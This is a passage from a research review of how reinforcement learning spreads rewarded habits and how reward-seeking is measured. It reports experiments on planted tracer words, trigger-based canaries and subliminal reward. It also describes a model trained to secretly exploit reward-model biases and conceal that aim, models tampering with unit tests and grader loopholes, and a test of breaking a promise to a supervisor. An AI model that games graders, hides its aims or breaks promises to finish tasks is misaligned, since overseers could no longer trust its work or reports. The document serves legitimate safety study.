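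Another experiment allows an independent check. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) trained two versions of Llama-3.1-8B on chat prompts, one that reasons before it answers and one that answers directly. A reward model scored the responses, and the researchers added a bonus of half a standard deviation whenever a response contained "absolutely". These are the shares of rollouts with the word:

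| Step | Answers directly | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1% |
| 40 | 3% | 15% |
| 70 | 19% | 96% |
| 100 | 95% | 96% |

Under a constant push, the log-odds would rise by the same amount at every step. In the version that answers directly, they rose by about 0.07 per step between steps 40 and 70 and by 0.15 per step between steps 70 and 100. In the version that reasons first, they rose by about 0.07 per step over the first 40 steps and by at least 0.16 per step over the next 30. The push roughly doubled as the word became more common, so it seems to be weaker for rare words.

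The same table also shows that the starting rate isn't the only factor, since the version that reasons first used the word less at the start but took it up sooner. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, found this on a larger scale in 325 reinforcement learning runs on coding problems with a loophole in the grader. They recorded when half of the rollouts exploited the loophole. A model that exploited it more often before training sometimes took much longer to reach that point. The order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of rollouts per problem also affected the timing. Runs with more rollouts per problem got there earlier, as we would expect if the slow part is waiting for a rare behaviour to appear.

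Deng and colleagues also measured the effect of chance. When they used five runs of a training recipe to predict the typical onset in five more runs of the same recipe, the prediction was off by 24% on average. Prime Intellect gives only one figure per word, so chance could easily explain the one-step difference between "copper" and "ocean", but it is unlikely to explain why a word takes nearly four times as long as the constant-push law predicts.

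Their own simulator was off by only 11%, although they had fitted it to ten runs of a much smaller model. It too adds up changes in log-odds, but it also lets a rewarded rollout on one problem change behaviour on others, an effect that a law with a single word and a single rate of growth leaves out.

Prime Intellect also reports that the variance of the hidden reward peaks within two steps of a word's takeoff. This is nearly true by definition, because the variance of a yes-or-no reward, *p*(1 − *p*), is highest when *p* is 50%, and the company defines takeoff as the point where the word passes 50% and stays there.

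### Competition from the visible task

The hidden reward was only part of the score, so the rest of the score might affect how quickly the model picked up the word. Prime Intellect kept the prompts and the hidden reward for "silver" the same and changed only how the program calculated the visible reward:

| What earned the visible reward | Visible reward during training | Steps until half the texts had "silver" |
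|---|---|---|
| Passing every rule at once | stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Passing the easiest rule | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Passing any one rule | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all rules | rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

Use of "silver" grew fastest when the visible task was impossible and slowest when the model could steadily improve at it. Prime Intellect attributes this to competition between the visible reward and the reward for the hidden word. Each training step carries a limited amount of information about which responses were better, and if every response gets the same visible reward, all of that information concerns the hidden word.

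We can calculate how strong this competition is for algorithms such as GRPO, which divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose one of eight rollouts contains "silver", which has a hidden weight of 0.1. If all eight have the same visible reward, the rollout with "silver" gets an advantage of +2.65, and it would get the same advantage if the weight were 0.01. If the visible reward instead varies between rollouts with a standard deviation of 0.15, the word adds about 0.57 to that rollout's advantage on average, and about a tenth as much at a weight of 0.01. So even a tiny bias in a grader can have a large effect on prompts where the model always succeeds or always fails.

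The table's gap between 38 and 77 steps is large enough to take seriously, but the gaps between 47, 51 and 58 are small enough to be due to chance. In a separate experiment with no added instructions, apparently on the same task as the fourth row, "silver" took off at step 64 instead of 58.

In related experiments on coding problems, Deng and colleagues found that training on easy problems first made models exploit the loophole sooner than many other orders did. They suggest that this order left the hard problems together at the end, where correct solutions were rare and competed little with the exploit.

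Two attempts to block the word backfired. Prime Intellect added a rule against any word containing the letter "v", including "silver". The rule also excluded many ordinary words, so the visible reward stopped improving, and the model then took up "silver" anyway. In the other attempt, the prompt included an instruction not to write about metals or metallic colours. "Silver" took off at step 41 with this instruction and at step 64 without it. In a model with three billion parameters, it took off at step 53 with the instruction and at step 66 without it.

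Prime Intellect suspects that mentioning metals makes "silver" more likely despite the "do not". If so, the instruction would have raised the word's starting rate, which would explain the faster takeoff. Counting "silver" under each prompt before training would test this. OpenAI's instruction to Codex not to talk about goblins also mentions the creatures it is meant to keep out, but OpenAI gave it to a finished model. This experiment suggests a risk only if such a prompt is present during reinforcement learning.

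### Words that came along with "Tuesday"

Rewarding one word sometimes changed how often the model used others. In the run that rewarded "Tuesday", the rates of nine other words that Prime Intellect was tracking changed by more than five percentage points. "Iron" rose by 20 points, "seven" by 12, "river" and "whisper" by 10 each, "ocean" by 8, and "midnight" and "sword" by 7 each, while "crystal" and "lantern" became less common. In the run that rewarded "copper", almost nothing else changed.

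According to Prime Intellect, the difference lies in how well each word suits the setting. A forest story can easily include a copper key, but a day of the week belongs in a more specific, adventurous story, and those stories also mention iron and rivers more often. The reward for "Tuesday" would then have favoured a whole style of story. This fits with GRPO, which applies the bonus to every word in a story that mentions Tuesday.

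This could also have happened by chance. At the start only about one story in 640 mentioned Tuesday, so the first few rewarded stories strongly influenced what came next. If they happened to mention iron, "iron" would have risen with "Tuesday" even if the two were unconnected. "Copper" was nearly as rare and no other words rose with it, which counts somewhat against this explanation, but there was only one run of each. Repeating the "Tuesday" run with different random seeds would help distinguish chance from the style explanation. If "iron" rose every time, that would suggest style, while a different set of words each time would suggest chance.

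The extra words could mislead anyone using a planted tracer. An experimenter who sees "iron" becoming more frequent might look for a reward that favours "iron" when none exists. The extra words could also be useful, since a sudden shift in several unrelated words may reveal a reward that nobody suspected.

Prime Intellect's experiment measures uptake, meaning whether a model acquires a rewarded habit and how quickly. It doesn't show whether the habit spreads to new conditions, because the company counted the words on the same prompts where it rewarded them. To measure spread, it would have needed to reward "silver" under one system prompt or task and count it under others. Zhao and colleagues made this kind of comparison with "goblin", though they taught models the word by imitation. The closest evidence of spread in Prime Intellect's account comes from a tester, Michelle Chen, who adapted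 the set-up and got goblin-themed language "even in unrelated contexts", but the account gives no rates.

The effects of reward can also spread within a single response. Penalising a word in a model's answers can make the word rarer in the reasoning that comes before them.

### A marker that depends on a trigger

Companies that offer chat assistants often promise not to train on documents that customers upload, but customers have no way to check. In *Behavioral Canaries*, Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026), who work at Google, planted markers to test whether an outside auditor could detect a broken promise from the finished model's behaviour.

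The auditor acts as an ordinary customer who uploads documents, asks questions and rates the answers. A small share of these interactions are canaries, and each canary has three parts:

1. The document contains a rare trigger, such as "[Protocol Marker: X]" with a random code in place of X.
2. The question comes with an instruction to insert a certain pattern into the answer if the document contains the trigger.
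3. The answer contains the pattern, which is a run of emoji, a string of punctuation such as "!?!?!?", or a meaningless signature such as "ZXYPRKLMQST".

The auditor's ratings then favour the pattern, but only when the trigger is present. In the simulation, a program removed the pattern before judging an answer's quality, so that the pattern couldn't affect that judgement. It approved 60% of good answers and 40% of bad ones. If the document contained the trigger, the program raised the chance of approval for answers with the pattern and lowered it for answers without, by a bias that Chen and colleagues capped at 0.1. A further correction kept the average rating about the same for documents with and without the trigger, so that a model couldn't just learn that documents with the trigger earn higher ratings.

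If the company keeps its promise, it trains on the questions, answers and ratings but not the documents, so the model has no data on which documents contained the trigger and cannot link the trigger to the pattern. If the company breaks its promise and includes the documents, a reward model can learn that link and pass it on to the policy.

### Scoring a marker too rare to count

The effect is much too small to find by counting patterns in answers, so Chen and colleagues measured probabilities directly. Some commercial interfaces let customers see token probabilities. The researchers took a question about a document the model had not trained on, together with the beginning of an ordinary answer, and calculated how probable the pattern was as the next piece of text. A pattern *m* usually consists of several tokens, so its log-probability after the text *x* is a sum:

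$$\log p(m \mid x) = \sum_{i} \log p(m_i \mid x,\, m_1, \ldots, m_{i-1})$$

They did this twice for each question, once with the trigger in the document and once without, and averaged the difference over many questions:

$$s = \text{mean}\big[\log p(m \mid \text{trigger}) - \log p(m \mid \text{no trigger})\big]$$

A positive *s* means the trigger makes the pattern more likely. The question and the start of the answer are the same both times, so most other influences cancel out.

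Models trained in breach of the promise had an average *s* of about 0.08 on one set of documents and 0.12 on a set of meeting transcripts. Since *s* is a difference between natural logarithms, the trigger multiplied the pattern's probability by about 1.08 and 1.13 respectively. If the pattern appeared in 1 in 10,000 answers, an auditor would need over 20 million answers with the trigger and as many without it to detect an 8% rise reliably by counting.

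Scoring probabilities doesn't show whether anyone would ever see the pattern, because a rise from one in a trillion to ten in a trillion scores the same as a rise from 1% to 10%. The score also covers only one position in the answer, so it would miss a model that had learned to put the pattern somewhere else. A sensible tracer study would therefore report ordinary counts whenever the marker is common enough.

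Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, used log-probabilities to detect a similarly faint effect, but this one had spread. Their small models wrote lists of invented syllables or numbers, which were scored by a judge model made to prefer one animal, such as elephants. The model in training never saw the animal's name. Each run was paired with another that had the same starting parameters and prompts but a judge that preferred a different animal. After 80 steps, Kim and Choi compared the probabilities of the two animals' names as answers to preference questions, which the judge had never scored.

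Kim and Choi could test 46 combinations of model, judge, list type and animals. In 17 of them, the names had shifted towards the judge's favourite by more than chance would explain. A typical shift changed the ratio of the two names' probabilities by about 7%, and in several combinations the animals that the models named hardly changed. The twin runs were essential because training also moved the names for reasons unrelated to the animal. That shared movement varied between 1.4 and 8.5 times as much as the effect itself. When Kim and Choi removed only the part of the reward on which the two judges differed, the effect disappeared. So a reward in one condition can shift probabilities in another by an amount that counting words would not reveal.

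### How reliable the alarm is

For each of their two sets of documents, Chen and colleagues trained 100 policies, 50 that kept the promise and 50 that broke it. Canaries made up 1% of the training examples. On the main set, the AUROC was 0.756, meaning that a randomly chosen policy that broke the promise had a 75.6% chance of having a higher *s* than a randomly chosen one that kept it. Guessing would give 0.5. With the threshold set so that at most 10% of the policies that kept the promise triggered an alarm, the test caught 67% of those that broke it. On the meeting transcripts, the AUROC was 0.762 and the test caught 60%.

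An older canary method inserts a random string into a document and checks whether the trained model has memorised it. Here it did no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.54. Reinforcement learning taught the models a preference without teaching them the text, so an auditor has to look for a change in behaviour.

Half of the policies in this experiment were dishonest, and with that mixture about 87% of alarms are correct. Real violations may be much less common. Imagine that an auditor tests 1,000 companies and 5% of them break the rule. The test catches about 34 of the 50 violators but also accuses 95 of the 950 honest companies, so only about 26% of its alarms are correct:

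$$\frac{0.67 \times 0.05}{0.67 \times 0.05 + 0.10 \times 0.95} \approx 0.26$$

The 67% is itself uncertain, with an interval from 33% to 77%. At the lower end, only 15% of alarms would be correct.

A stricter threshold might help. Chen and colleagues report that the detection rate stayed about the same when they lowered the false-alarm rate from 10% to 1%, because some of the dishonest policies had picked up a strong signal and others almost none. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, about 78% of alarms would be correct even if only 5% of companies broke the rule. But 50 honest policies are too few to establish such a low rate, since a test that flags none of them could still have a false-alarm rate of nearly 6%. For now, an auditor could use the method to choose which companies to examine more closely, but not to prove that a company broke the rule.

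Scores for answer quality were practically the same with and without the canaries. The signature was the strongest marker and punctuation the weakest. The signal was clear when canaries made up 1% of the examples, weaker at 0.5%, and close to zero at 0.1%.

### Amplified or weakened

Chen and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as a "lossy transmission process". When the trigger was present, their reward model scored the pattern 0.48 points higher, but the policy's log-probability rose by only 0.08, which is 17% of the reward model's increase. On the meeting transcripts, the figure was 23%. Prime Intellect, by contrast, writes that reinforcement learning amplifies even patterns that start near 0%.

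The conflict arises partly because Prime Intellect compares a word's final rate with its starting rate, while Chen and colleagues compare the policy with the reward model. Chen and colleagues' policies did become very slightly more likely to write the pattern after the trigger, which counts as amplification by Prime Intellect's standard.

The 17% is also hard to interpret because it divides a change in log-probability by a difference in reward, which has different units. At the optimum under a drift penalty, the log-probability gap equals the reward gap divided by β. Chen and colleagues used GRPO with a β of 0.04, so a reward gap of 0.48 could have raised the log-probability by about 12. This estimate is rough, since GRPO also rescales rewards and the two scores come from different documents. But the observed change of 0.08 is so far below 12 that the training runs must have ended long before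 the optimum. The small percentage therefore reflects how far training had gone at least as much as any general property of reinforcement learning.

There is still a very large difference to explain. "Copper" became 160 times as common in 45 steps, while the canary pattern became about 1.1 times as probable. The study that rewarded "absolutely" is useful here because it also had a reward model:

| | Prime Intellect | *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* | Chen and colleagues |
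|---|---|---|---|
| Marker | ordinary word | ordinary word | emoji, punctuation or random letters |
| Training examples that favour it | all | all | 1% |
| How the reward reaches the policy | directly from a program | as a bonus added to a reward model's score | through a reward model trained on noisy ratings |
| Result | "copper" from 0.3% to 50% in 45 steps | "absolutely" from 3% to 95% in 100 steps | pattern 8% to 13% more probable |

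The most important difference is probably how often training can reward the marker. In Prime Intellect's runs, all 12,800 responses could earn the hidden reward. If only 1% of examples had carried it, 128 responses could have earned it, and at the starting rate of "copper", probably none of them would have contained the word. Chen and colleagues had the same problem with a single unusual symbol, which was so improbable that the policy never produced it. They found that a forceful instruction to write the pattern worked better because it gave the policy some examples to learn from.

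That instruction may have made the measured effect smaller. The policies trained on questions that told them to insert the pattern, but the test questions did not. A policy could have learned to follow the instruction reliably and still have little tendency to write the pattern without it. Chen and colleagues set a harder test than Prime Intellect in this respect, because they measured whether the habit carried over to questions without the instruction.

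The share of examples that favour a marker can affect its spread for reasons other than chance. In the multiplication experiment by Li and colleagues, a shared wrong answer became more common under GRPO when more than about 27% of prompts accepted it. Below that share it became less common, because the prompts that rejected it made it less likely. This would favour a word rewarded on all prompts over a canary. The comparison isn't exact, because ordinary examples in the canary study did not penalise the pattern. But a reward model might well give a lower score to an ordinary answer that contains a string of random letters, which would have the same effect.

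The size of the reward also differed. A bonus of half a standard deviation for "absolutely" is large compared with the ordinary differences between answers. The canary ratings changed the probability of approval by at most ten percentage points, and every rating was also partly random. If the reward model's scores for different answers to the same question varied by several points, a preference of 0.48 would have been small once GRPO had divided it by that spread.

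A reward model trained on ratings can lose some of the signal, because it has to learn the preference from noisy examples, but this does not always happen. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) tested a reward model that had to learn a formatting preference from its training data. Biased examples making up less than 1% of the data were enough to shift the reward model significantly, and both DPO and reinforcement learning then easily exploited the bias. Language models often produce lists and bold text anyway, so there would have been many more examples to reward than with a random signature. The experiment in which "Absolutely" rose to 95% also used a reward model, but it is a weaker comparison because the bonus was added separately and the reward model did not have to learn it.

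Reward models can also pass on preferences that nobody deliberately added. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, models trained without any bonus became more likely to end an answer by offering further help. The increase was 18 percentage points in the version that answers directly and 23 in the version that reasons first. We would not expect changes this large if reinforcement learning always weakened a reward model's preferences.

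The drift penalty probably contributed too. Its weight was ten to forty times as large in the canary study as in the study of "absolutely", although weights in different training programs aren't strictly comparable. In a coding experiment by Zhao and colleagues, a penalty of 0.05, close to the 0.04 that Chen and colleagues used with GRPO, stopped the model from exploiting a loophole that it otherwise used in about half of its answers. The penalty also prevented most of the model's improvement in coding.

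Nobody has varied these factors one at a time with the same marker, so we can't say how much each contributes. I expect the number of rewarded examples to matter most. The canary signal nearly vanished when canaries fell from 1% to 0.1% of the data, while switching between two algorithms or two base models made no significant difference.

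## Using style choices to test what a model learned from reward

Rewarding a word can make a model use it more, but the increase doesn't show what the model has learned. The model may have added the word to a list of habits, or it may have learned to aim for whatever the grader scores highly and use the word as a means to that. OpenAI's evidence about goblins fits either account. So do the experiments that rewarded "silver" and "Tuesday", because both kinds of model would use a rewarded word more often.

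The accounts make different predictions about habits that no grader rewarded. If a model has learned a list of habits, information that graders like a new one gives it no reason to adopt it. If the model aims to please the grader, it should adopt the new habit, and it should also drop an old one when it has information that graders have come to dislike it. One test is to train a model to exploit some supposed preferences of its graders and check whether it exploits others. Another is to change what a model believes about its grader and then examine its coding style.

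### Quirks held out of training

In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden aim of pleasing reward models. They invented 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, each of which a model could exploit by adopting a quirk. These are some of the quirks:

- putting chocolate in recipes, even where it doesn't belong
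- naming Python variables in the style `camelCase`, although the convention is `snake_case`
- writing numbers with a decimal place, as in "August has 31.0 days"
- giving a country's population in brackets whenever the country comes up
- not advising people with health questions to see a doctor

Most of these are harmless, though the last one isn't. The training had three stages:

1. The model trained on 522,670 synthetic documents, such as paper abstracts, company memos and chat logs, about a fictional Oxford study that had discovered the biases. According to the documents, users did not actually like the behaviours that reward models favoured.
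2. For SFT, the researchers instructed the model to maximise its reward-model score and to plan each answer in a hidden scratchpad. They then deleted the instruction and the plans, which left ordinary questions with quirky answers, and trained the model to imitate those answers.
3. Reinforcement learning ran for 100 steps. The grader gave points for each quirk, as a reward model with these biases would, and a large penalty for any mention of reward-model biases, so the model also learned to conceal its aim.

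Five of the biases appeared in the documents, but the later stages did not reward the matching quirks. These held-out quirks were to include a colour word in Spanish answers, compliment the user in Chinese answers, add rhymes about the task after a poem, leave climate change out of environmental discussions, and end legal discussions with advice to report crimes to 911. Marks and colleagues removed every SFT example in which any of the five could have applied, including all Spanish conversations.

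They then gave the model ordinary chat questions and had another model judge the answers. The rate for a quirk is the number of answers that showed it, divided by the number in which it could have occurred:

| Stage | Trained quirks | Held-out quirks |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Claude 3.5 Haiku | 23% ± 2 | 17% ± 4 |
| After the documents | 21% ± 2 | 20% ± 2 |
| After SFT | 33% ± 3 | 34% ± 3 |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% ± 2 | 45% ± 3 |

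The five held-out quirks rose by 28 percentage points and the 47 trained ones by 14, so the model learned more than a list of 47 habits. The result was similar when Marks and colleagues held out two other sets of five. The larger rise in the held-out quirks doesn't mean that quirks spread better without a reward, because the two groups contain different behaviours and five is a small number.

The documents alone barely changed how often the quirks appeared, even though they raised the model's average probability of the correct answer on a multiple-choice test about their content from 42% to 90%. This is partly because the researchers had placed a special tag before each document to keep the model from imitating it. When they left the tag out, the quirks became more common at this stage too.

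About 25 points of the 28-point rise in held-out quirks depended on the documents. The rise could also have come from training on strange answers, which might make a model strange in general, so that one that has learned to add irrelevant film recommendations also adds irrelevant rhymes. To test this, Marks and colleagues repeated the SFT and reinforcement learning without the documents. The held-out quirks rose only 3 points, from 17% to 20%, and for the other two sets they became less common.

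The held-out quirks may also have leaked into training, since a manual check found a few SFT examples that contained them. The model trained without the documents also learned the trained quirks poorly, so the documents might just have made it easier to learn from the leaked examples. Marks and colleagues therefore trained another model with the documents and reinforcement learning but no SFT, and its held-out quirks still became more common.

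That rules out leaked SFT examples as a necessary cause, but reinforcement learning may have rewarded the held-out quirks indirectly. The grader ignored those quirks but still scored answers that contained them. If a Spanish recipe included both chocolate and a colour word, for instance, the points for chocolate would also reinforce the colour word. Marks and colleagues reply that if such quirks did tend to occur together, it was probably because the model associated both with pleasing reward models, since most documents discussed only one bias. That is plausible, but removing prompts that could elicit both kinds of quirk from reinforcement learning would have been a cleaner test.

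### Biases the model met only in the prompt

A second test used biases that did not appear in the training documents. The prompt contained several news articles, one of which reported that reward models favoured a feature such as em dashes, code blocks or the words "riveting" or "nuanced", and then asked about a different article. In other versions, the article attributed the same preference to mathematicians, physicists, academic reviewers or people learning English. If the model were merely suggestible, it would adopt the habit regardless of who was said to like it.

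Before SFT, it made almost no difference whether the taste belonged to reward models or to the other groups. Over the later training, the difference grew by 11 percentage points. This is good evidence of an aim specific to reward models, because nobody had rewarded the model for these habits or trained it on documents about them. However, the difference also grew, though less on average, in models that hadn't gone through the document training. Marks and colleagues suggest that this may be related to a general decline in answer quality, but they can't explain why the decline would affect reward models more than mathematicians.

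The same model shows how hard it is to recognise an aim from habits alone. Marks and colleagues asked four teams to investigate it without telling them how it had been trained. Three teams had access to training data and found the documents about reward models, the fastest in an hour and a half. The fourth could only talk to the model. It spent more than 70 researcher-hours, noticed fewer than 15% of the quirks and never found their cause, partly because it could not rule out that someone had trained each quirk directly. The other teams could see that the fine-tuning data contained no demonstrations of some quirks.

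### An open replication

In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the experiment with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and released the model and data. They used the same documents but replaced the later stages with DPO. For each prompt, they generated four answers with an instruction to maximise the reward-model score and two without it. They ranked the answers by how many biases each exploited, then paired the top two with the bottom two.

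DPO made both the trained and the held-out quirks more common. When Sheshadri and colleagues instead used SFT on the high-scoring answers, the trained quirks became more common, but the held-out ones became rarer than they had been after training on the documents alone.

Their explanation concerns mistakes in filtering. Suppose that a Spanish answer slips through the filter, and that it contains unnecessary decimals but no colour word. SFT teaches the model to imitate the whole answer, so it also teaches the model to write Spanish without colour words. DPO instead increases this difference:

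$$\log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{chosen}})}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_{\text{chosen}})} \;-\; \log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}})}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_{\text{rejected}})}$$

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and π<sub>start</sub> is the probability before DPO. If neither answer contains a colour word, the absence of one contributes about equally to both terms and largely cancels. This leaves the contrast between an answer that exploits several biases and one that exploits few or none.

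This explanation is plausible, but Sheshadri and colleagues offer it only as a possibility. It also doesn't show that SFT is generally worse at teaching an aim, because SFT raised the held-out quirks from 20% to 34% in the original experiment. The two experiments used different models, filters and training settings, and any of these differences could have affected the results. Repeating the SFT run without the mislabelled examples would test the explanation directly.

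The replication was less successful with biases described only in the prompt. Llama exploited biases attributed to reward models slightly more often than biases attributed to other groups, but the confidence intervals largely overlapped. The finding that held-out quirks become more common was therefore replicated in a second model, but the evidence for an aim that extends to entirely new biases comes mainly from Claude 3.5 Haiku.

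Sheshadri and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal state into separate features. One feature was active when the model gave a country's population, added a needless decimal, recommended films or encouraged users to vote. It was also active on the documents about reward models. One would expect a shared feature if the quirks served a common aim. But in the original Llama the same feature responded mostly to technical and scientific text, and its activity alone does not show that it caused the quirks.

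In both experiments, the researchers told the model about the biases through documents that linked dozens of unrelated habits to one source. The answers used for SFT came from a model instructed to maximise its score. The experiments therefore show that a model can learn to please its grader when it has a description of the grader's biases and training that rewards acting on some of them. They don't show that rewarding a playful style, as OpenAI did, would produce such an aim by itself. The setup isn't wholly artificial, though, because researchers do publish papers about the biases of real reward models, and those papers can end up in pretraining text.

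### Two copies with opposite beliefs

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, also trains models on synthetic documents. The Anthropic experiment used documents to help create the aim, whereas this study introduces them after the training under study, to test whether that training had already made the model reward-seeking. The researchers measure reward-seeking by how much a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader's preferences change.

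Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) give a simple example of the behaviour in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the same work. They asked a late training checkpoint of o3, an older OpenAI reasoning model, for a random odd number. The prompt also contained a stray block of data about a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

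Prompts like this can reveal reward-seeking, but they measure it poorly because models may recognise them as tests. When GPT-5.5 saw a conflict between a grader's preferred style and a user's, it treated the conflict as a test and submitted code in the user's style. A model's written reasoning also does not always reveal reward-seeking. In tests designed to elicit it, two o3 checkpoints reasoned about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%.

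Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the models' beliefs by further training. Their documents described preferences about three choices in Python code:

- building a list with a one-line expression called a list comprehension, or with a loop that adds one item at a time
- putting text in double or single quotation marks
- writing defensive code, which catches errors and carries on, or code that stops as soon as something goes wrong

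These choices have several qualities of a good tracer: they are harmless, quick to measure and common in many kinds of task, and neither option is the correct one. Their baseline rate doesn't have to be low, because the experiment compares two copies of the same model.

Teaching a model only that graders like list comprehensions would not show whether it uses them to please graders, since it might assume that users like them too. A similar problem arose in early experiments, in which the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional EU law that required list comprehensions. The model started to use them, but its reasoning showed that it had concluded that the leadership wanted to comply with the law.

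To prevent this, the documents set two authorities against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers double quotes and users prefer single quotes. The other copy learns the reverse. If *R* is the share of programs with double quotes, the grader gap is:

$$\text{grader gap} = R(\text{grader: double, users: single}) - R(\text{grader: single, users: double})$$

Suppose the first copy uses double quotes in 70% of its programs and the second in 40%. The gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. If the model followed users instead, the first copy would use double quotes less often than the second, and the gap would be negative.

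Percentage points are misleading near 0% and 100%, where a rate has little room to move, so Højmark and colleagues also calculate the gap in log-odds:

$$\ln\frac{0.70}{0.30} - \ln\frac{0.40}{0.60} \approx 0.847 + 0.405 \approx 1.25$$

A simple model helps to interpret the result. Let *b* be the log-odds of double quotes without any documents. Suppose that documents about the grader's taste move the log-odds by *g* in the direction it prefers, and documents about users' taste move them by *u*. The log-odds are then *b* + *g* − *u* in the first copy and *b* − *g* + *u* in the second, and the gap is:

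$$(b + g - u) - (b - g + u) = 2(g - u)$$

The model's baseline tendency to use double quotes, *b*, cancels out. But the gap shows only how much more the grader influences the model than users do. A gap of zero could mean that neither influences the model or that both influence it equally.

The experiments compare four authorities: the grader, users of coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law, which is included as a control that should matter little. The authorities are compared in pairs. Each one in a pair gets about 4,600 documents, and the two sets have almost exactly the same total length. The documents describe what the authorities prefer and never how AI models behave, so a model can't simply imitate behaviour described in them.

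### Models with known loyalties

To check whether the gap measures what it should, Højmark and colleagues built three models with known loyalties. They started from gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and gave it tasks in which the grader, the user and the leadership wanted different things. They kept the attempts that satisfied one chosen authority, rewrote the reasoning to present pleasing that authority as the model's own goal, and used the results for supervised fine-tuning.

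On short Python tasks, every gap favoured the authority that the model had learned to please. For list comprehensions, for example, the grader-pleasing model favoured the grader over users by 81 percentage points. The three coding styles gave similar results. In three further sets of coding tasks, the grader-pleasing and leadership-pleasing models nearly always favoured the authority they had learned to please, but the user-pleasing model slightly favoured the grader in all three.

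The measurement may not be at fault here. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, and training it to please users moved the gap towards users in all four sets of tasks, though not always enough to change its sign. The user-pleasing model was also the least thoroughly trained of the three. When asked directly, it named users as its priority in 82% of answers, whereas the grader-pleasing model named the grader in 99%. Still, the result suggests that a change in the gap between two versions of a model is more reliable than the gap's absolute size.

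Højmark and colleagues ran another check on two models that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had independently trained on coding problems until they learned to tamper with the unit tests that scored them. They measured the gap for list comprehensions on short Python tasks, averaged over the three pairings that included the grader. It rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that cheated. In Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, it rose from 2 points to 15.

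This is better evidence about ordinary reward than the Anthropic experiment, because the change didn't require documents about graders' tastes. Redwood rewarded solutions that passed tests, and the belief documents never mentioned the cheating methods. The model's style still followed the grader more closely, though a model that had learned only a list of tricks for passing tests would have no obvious reason to change its quotation marks or loops to suit a grader.

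The size of the effect varied a great deal. Redwood had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had absorbed the training more deeply than Kimi, which fits the results. The documents may also have suited Kimi less well, since they concern OpenAI's grader and leadership. Reward-seeking also differs from reward hacking. A model might hack rewards out of habit, for example by always skipping difficult tests, with no representation of a grader. A reward-seeking model might behave impeccably because it believes the grader rewards good behaviour.

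### The rise during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run that improved o3's capabilities, none of which had received safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering three coding styles, six pairs of authorities and both directions. They measured the style of the code in 14 sets of tasks, ten of which also involved an ethical conflict, such as whether to falsify a compliance report.

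On average, the gap between the grader and each other authority grew from the early checkpoint to the late one. The gaps between users, leadership and EU law changed much less. But the growth was uneven. These are the estimated probabilities that the gap was larger at the late checkpoint than at the early one:

| Tasks | Grader against users | Grader against leadership | Grader against EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
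| Short Python tasks | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Coding with a promise to keep or break | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| Coding with an ethical dilemma | 0.171 | 0.886 | 1.000 |
| Longer programming exercises | 0.658 | 0.806 | 0.598 |
| Average of all 14 sets | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

In the ethical dilemmas, the models' choices probably shifted away from the grader's preferred style and toward the users'. In the longer exercises, which are closest to everyday programming, there is only weak evidence of any shift toward the grader's. Højmark and colleagues don't know why. These tasks may elicit less reward-seeking, or the models may recall the documents less often while working on a harder problem.

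The values of 1.000 also make the result look more certain than it is. They account for the limited number of answers but not for chance differences between training runs, since the researchers trained only one copy for each combination of beliefs. The researchers repeated one combination five times on a smaller model, and the final rates of list comprehensions ranged from 82% to 86%. This range is reassuringly narrow, but any two repeats shared more than 80% of their documents, so independent runs would probably vary more.

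The most serious alternative explanation is that later checkpoints recall the documents more often. In the ten sets of tasks with ethical conflicts, among the 20% of answers with the longest reasoning, the share whose reasoning mentioned the preferences from the documents rose from about 1% at the early checkpoint to 11% at the late one.

The nearly flat gaps between the other authorities can't rule this out. The grader may have influenced the model more than the others from the beginning, while users, leadership and EU law influenced it about equally. If the model then recalled the documents more often, every gap that included the grader would widen and the others would stay near zero, which is roughly what happened.

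Højmark and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only answers whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly. The average grader gaps still grew, with estimated probabilities of at least 0.997. This is the best evidence against the recall explanation, but it rests on few answers, since at most 1.1% of those in any of the ten sets passed the filter at the early checkpoint. Better recall probably explains some of the rise but seems unlikely to explain all of it.

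The later checkpoints might also find some documents more believable than others. After extensive training on coding problems, a claim that a grader checks quotation marks may seem more plausible than a claim that OpenAI's executives care about them. When the researchers asked the models to rate how realistic the documents were, the ratings fell slightly between the early and late checkpoints, by similar amounts for all the authorities. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that this is weak evidence against this explanation, because a model's ratings may not reflect how much the documents influenced it.

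### From coding style to broken promises

A model that changes its quotation marks to suit a grader harms nobody. To test whether the same sensitivity affects behaviour that matters, Højmark and colleagues replaced the coding styles with a choice between honesty and completing a task. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards completing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

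In the main test, the model needs a certain editing tool to finish a coding task. To get access, it has to promise a supervisor that it will never use the tool. It can then keep the promise and fail, or break it and finish. These are the shares of attempts in which it broke the promise:

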